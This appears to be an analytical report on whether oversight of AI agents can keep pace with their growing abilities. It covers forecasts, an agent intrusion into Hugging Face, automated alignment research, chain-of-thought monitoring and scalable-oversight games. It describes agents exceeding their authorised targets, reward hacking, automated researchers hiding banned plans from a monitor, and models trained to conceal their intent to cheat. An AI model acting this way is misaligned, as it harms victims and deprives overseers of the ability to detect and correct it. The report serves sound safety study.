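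Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone could support the idea of a single jump at Mythos, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Unreleased models matter especially for response because a developer's own staff have to deal with them first, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If Naam's rule applied to it, the horizon would double roughly every two months and grow by a factor of 1.8 during a 54-day delay. But the rule comes from models in METR's benchmark and may not hold for Anthropic's index.

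### Results from real work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents are much less reliable in practice than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

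Some of this gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a task, while a researcher who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam says this doesn't explain the whole gap. His 16-minute figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and would be lower without it.

In OpenAI's published figures, agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude, because two points can't test the shape of the curve and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks measured.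 Researchers may also have given agents a different mix of tasks as models improved.

If the pattern is real, the fast and slow accounts of progress are both partly right, because the length of tasks agents can complete some of the time is growing quickly, but the length they can complete dependably is growing slowly. Agents would then surprise the people responding to misbehaviour more often, but would still often reveal that misbehaviour unintentionally.

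### Fast and slow forecasts

Several forecasters became much more alarmed after METR's November report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland fears that humanity could lose control of its future in three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

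Other forecasts are less extreme. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that even in this small and unusually worried community, most people expect the gravest risks in a few years, not a few months.

Slower forecasts usually start from performance in real work. The 80% horizon at OpenAI would need about seven doublings to grow from Naam's figure of 16 minutes to a 40-hour week. That would take until early 2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, and more than a decade at the pace of the crude fit above. But benchmark forecasts based on a slower trend have already proved too cautious. In April, Lee calculated that week-long tasks would be within reach in 2027 if the horizon doubled every six or seven months.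 By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about that level on METR's newer tasks.

A developer can use a forecast of agents' abilities to estimate how many times it can try to fix a known failure and check whether the fix holds in the next model. Suppose each round takes four months. The developer gets three rounds if agents reach some dangerous level in a year, and seven if they reach it in early 2029. Faster growth also makes each round harder. If horizons doubled every two months, each fix would have to hold in an agent with four times the horizon of the one that failed.

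A round can take much less than four months when the developer knows what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test, inspired by the Hugging Face intrusion, that checks whether an agent goes beyond its authorised target when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after learning that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, which is less than half of a four-month doubling time.

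OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changes made after July. Astra still cheated on nearly half of CheatBench's tasks. But if developers can correct a failure this quickly once they have a good test for it, they would have time to correct a number of failures even under a fairly fast forecast. They would have much less time for failures that go unnoticed at first, like the three break-ins that Anthropic discovered only by searching its old test runs.

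## Can AI help the response keep pace?

Developers could find failures sooner and correct more of them if they gave much of the work to AI. An agent that can break into a company's network can also search the network's logs for an intruder, and one that can run machine-learning experiments can look for a way to train away an unwanted behaviour. Better abilities might therefore help the people who respond to misbehaviour as much as they help the agents that misbehave.

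Help from AI is probably the best reason to doubt that harmless misbehaviour becomes harder to respond to as agents grow more competent. Comparing fast-improving agents with slow-growing safety teams is misleading if the teams are using the same agents. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models, which already help to build their successors, could give the same boost to alignment research, the work of making models behave as people want.

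### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures, one at a time, in small models whose weights anyone can download.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that someone has disguised |
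| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
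| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, chose a training method, wrote a description of it and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again. Before each attempt, a monitor read the code and rejected any method that used the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

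Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 give a mean of 0.6. If any benchmark doesn't improve at all, the mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark at the expense of another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

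Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

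Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents spent nearly all their time testing and revising their ideas, which the people couldn't do. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to do well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was.

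Some of the published figures also make the human ideas look worse than they were. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60% to 70%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. People might have fixed some of those ideas if they had been allowed a second attempt.

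The agents don't have to be better than people to be useful, because each cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests they can already do this kind of work with little guidance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, an automated audit that puts models in difficult simulated situations. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was working to raise that same audit score, so the comparison probably overstates its success. But if the result holds more widely, each generation of models could help to correct the next.

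### What automated correction leaves out

All ten failures were well known and already had good tests. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and each attempt to correct one would need long and expensive runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason. The message boards at OpenAI were a failure of this kind.

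The study also didn't test whether the corrections last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because reinforcement learning is the most likely source of reward hacking, so a developer might correct a model and then teach it to cheat again in the next stage of training.

The automated researchers themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to hide a banned plan from the monitor that approved their code. None of the methods reported in the study came from a detected cheat. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. Developers therefore still need a way to check on the AI they use to correct other AI systems.

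### Reading 17,600 actions

The clearest real case of AI speeding up a response comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system for sorting security alerts first flagged the attack. Staff then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

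A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), so investigators had to pick out the important ones from thousands of failed attempts. At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. Attackers who can try so many routes leave so much evidence that AI may be the only practical way to get through it quickly.

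The safety filters on the first models that Hugging Face tried blocked requests containing the attackers' commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for the agents that attacked, so safeguards hindered the defenders more than the attackers. Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready before an incident. That would solve most of the problem for a large company, but a small one may not have the computers or the staff.

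The outside investigators at OpenAI also relied on AI. Wijk and colleagues say their inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it. But their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow. The investigators had to take much of it on trust, even though the model had also taken part in the attack and they could not rule out that it was misleading them. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes.

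Hugging Face was less likely to be misled in this way because its analyst and its attackers came from different developers. Investigators could also give the same logs to models from two developers, then read for themselves the passages where the models disagree. This would catch many ordinary errors, but not those that both models make.

Faster analysis also shortens only part of a response. Suppose evidence of misbehaviour takes 60 days to reach somebody who will act on it, and the analysis then takes 5 days. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 65 days to 60.5. The delay at OpenAI looked much like this. To shorten that kind of delay, AI would have to help people notice misbehaviour and see why it matters.

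### Monitoring the agents' reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought can sometimes spot misbehaviour before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. If such a monitor had been looking for plans to misbehave when an agent left the first note in OpenAI's package store, it could have raised the alarm nearly ten weeks before the alert that people acted on.

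OpenAI now plans to use much more computing power to monitor chains of thought, so that it can intervene sooner. It has already used monitors to search millions of past runs, more than any human team could have read, for the origins of the July incident. But it had first made the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in that incident. The search is therefore good evidence that monitors can find a known problem across millions of runs, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a new one.

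Monitoring still covers only part of the agent traffic inside AI companies.

The value of chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Earlier that year, another OpenAI team trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor saw in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention.

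A developer could easily mistake this for success. For example, an agent might cheat in 10% of runs and say so in 90% of those, so the monitor detects cheating in 9% of runs. After training, the agent might cheat in 6% of runs but say so in only 20% of those, so the monitor detects cheating in 1.2% of runs. Detected cheating would have fallen by 87%, but actual cheating would have fallen by only 40%, and undetected cheating would have risen from 1% of runs to 4.8%.

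This complicates the advice to fix harmless failures early. If a developer repairs a faulty task so that cheating no longer earns a reward, the model has less reason to learn to cheat or to hide it. But if the developer punishes the model for showing an intention to cheat while the cheat still earns a reward, training favours a model that cheats without showing it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that it is hard to define in training what counts as a reward hack, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

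Developers can partly protect themselves by keeping some monitors out of training. Chen and colleagues similarly hid one benchmark from their agents, but then used it to choose which methods to examine further. They therefore relied on Petri, which they had not used for any choice, as the final test. Monitors need the same care, because a developer that repeatedly picks the model with the cleanest reasoning is selecting for clean reasoning, even if it never trains on the monitor's verdicts.

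The low cheating rates of some of the newest models don't show which kind of fix produced them. OpenAI found that the July agents were still highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Overseeing a stronger system

Stronger models are harder for a fixed monitor to catch, so much depends on whether monitors improve as fast as agents. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play games against each other. One side was the overseer, and the other was a system trying to defeat it. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If E_o is the overseer's rating and E_s the other system's, then

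P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with a separate measure of general ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once better play is impossible. The slope of the rising part shows how much a player's rating improves as its general ability increases. If this slope is steeper for overseers than for the models they oversee, oversight gets easier as all models improve.

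| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer among them | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds a hidden malicious function in a program | Stronger system |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer |

The overseers gained more in three of the four games, which supports the optimistic case. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, the more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

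The results were much worse when the overseer was well behind. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success when a trusted model has to oversee one that is 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed oversight in steps, where the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each have a 51% chance overall. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

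These percentages are weak evidence about the chance of controlling a real agent, because the models were role-playing in simple games. In the Backdoor Code matches the researchers ran, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% estimate seems to extend the trend to stronger systems than they tested. Each game also produced a single winner, whereas a real monitor may get thousands of chances to notice something.

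The direction of the results is more useful than the exact numbers. Overseers seem able to keep up if they improve alongside the systems they oversee, and to do badly if they fall far behind. A developer that monitors its newest agents with an old model to save money creates such a gap. Using the newest model as the monitor closes the gap, but that monitor may misbehave in the same ways as the agents.

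### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new ability changes little until companies build useful products from it and organisations change how they work to use them. This can take decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity, so institutions have time to adapt. They also want governments to make society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover from them.

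On this view, the danger grows much more slowly than a time horizon that doubles every four months. A hospital won't let an agent run its wards as soon as a benchmark suggests it could. People will meet most failures in limited settings first, and learn to handle them before agents do anything critical. Hugging Face's recovery from the July intrusion is a fair example of resilience.

But AI companies use their agents before anybody else can adopt them, and an agent can attack an organisation that has never used one. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of that intrusion, and OpenAI says its research workloads often lack the safeguards its customers get. Slow adoption in hospitals and banks could not have delayed the attack, and rules that apply when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

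Slow adoption can make matters worse because it delays defences too. Hugging Face had AI systems monitoring its network and the skill to run its own model during an emergency. A hospital that is slow to adopt agents will probably also be slow to adopt AI monitors, while the agents that might attack it keep improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI company's internal controls are institutions too, and that these have changed quickly. OpenAI, for example, tightened its monitoring within months of the intrusion. This is reasonable, but it means the time available to respond depends on how fast a few companies improve their controls, and the slow pace of the wider economy no longer offers much protection.

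### When the response can keep pace

AI is most likely to help the response keep pace when developers use it for oversight as early as they use it to build agents. Monitors need to be close to the agents in ability and running when training begins, since the habits behind the July intrusion formed during training. Developers can achieve much of this by funding it.

Developers also need to turn a new failure into a test quickly, because automated researchers can do little without a test. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would build a realistic evaluation from a few examples of a newly found failure. They also propose training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations. Either could greatly shorten the time between first seeing a problem and correcting it, but a person or monitor still has to see the first example and recognise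 it as a problem.

It is harder to guarantee that the evidence stays reliable. Agents have to keep writing their plans in a form people can read, and developers could accidentally undermine this. People also have to check enough of the AI's analysis by hand to know how far to trust it. If monitors and agents started to conceal the same things, adding more monitors would not help much.

An alert also has to stop the agent, either automatically or by reaching a person with the authority to do it. People can't review every action of thousands of agents in time, so some of these decisions will have to be automatic, even though this will interrupt some legitimate work.

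When these conditions aren't met, a developer can still slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company did so temporarily because its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks. A pause keeps the agents from getting further ahead, but the response catches up only if the developer uses the time to improve it.
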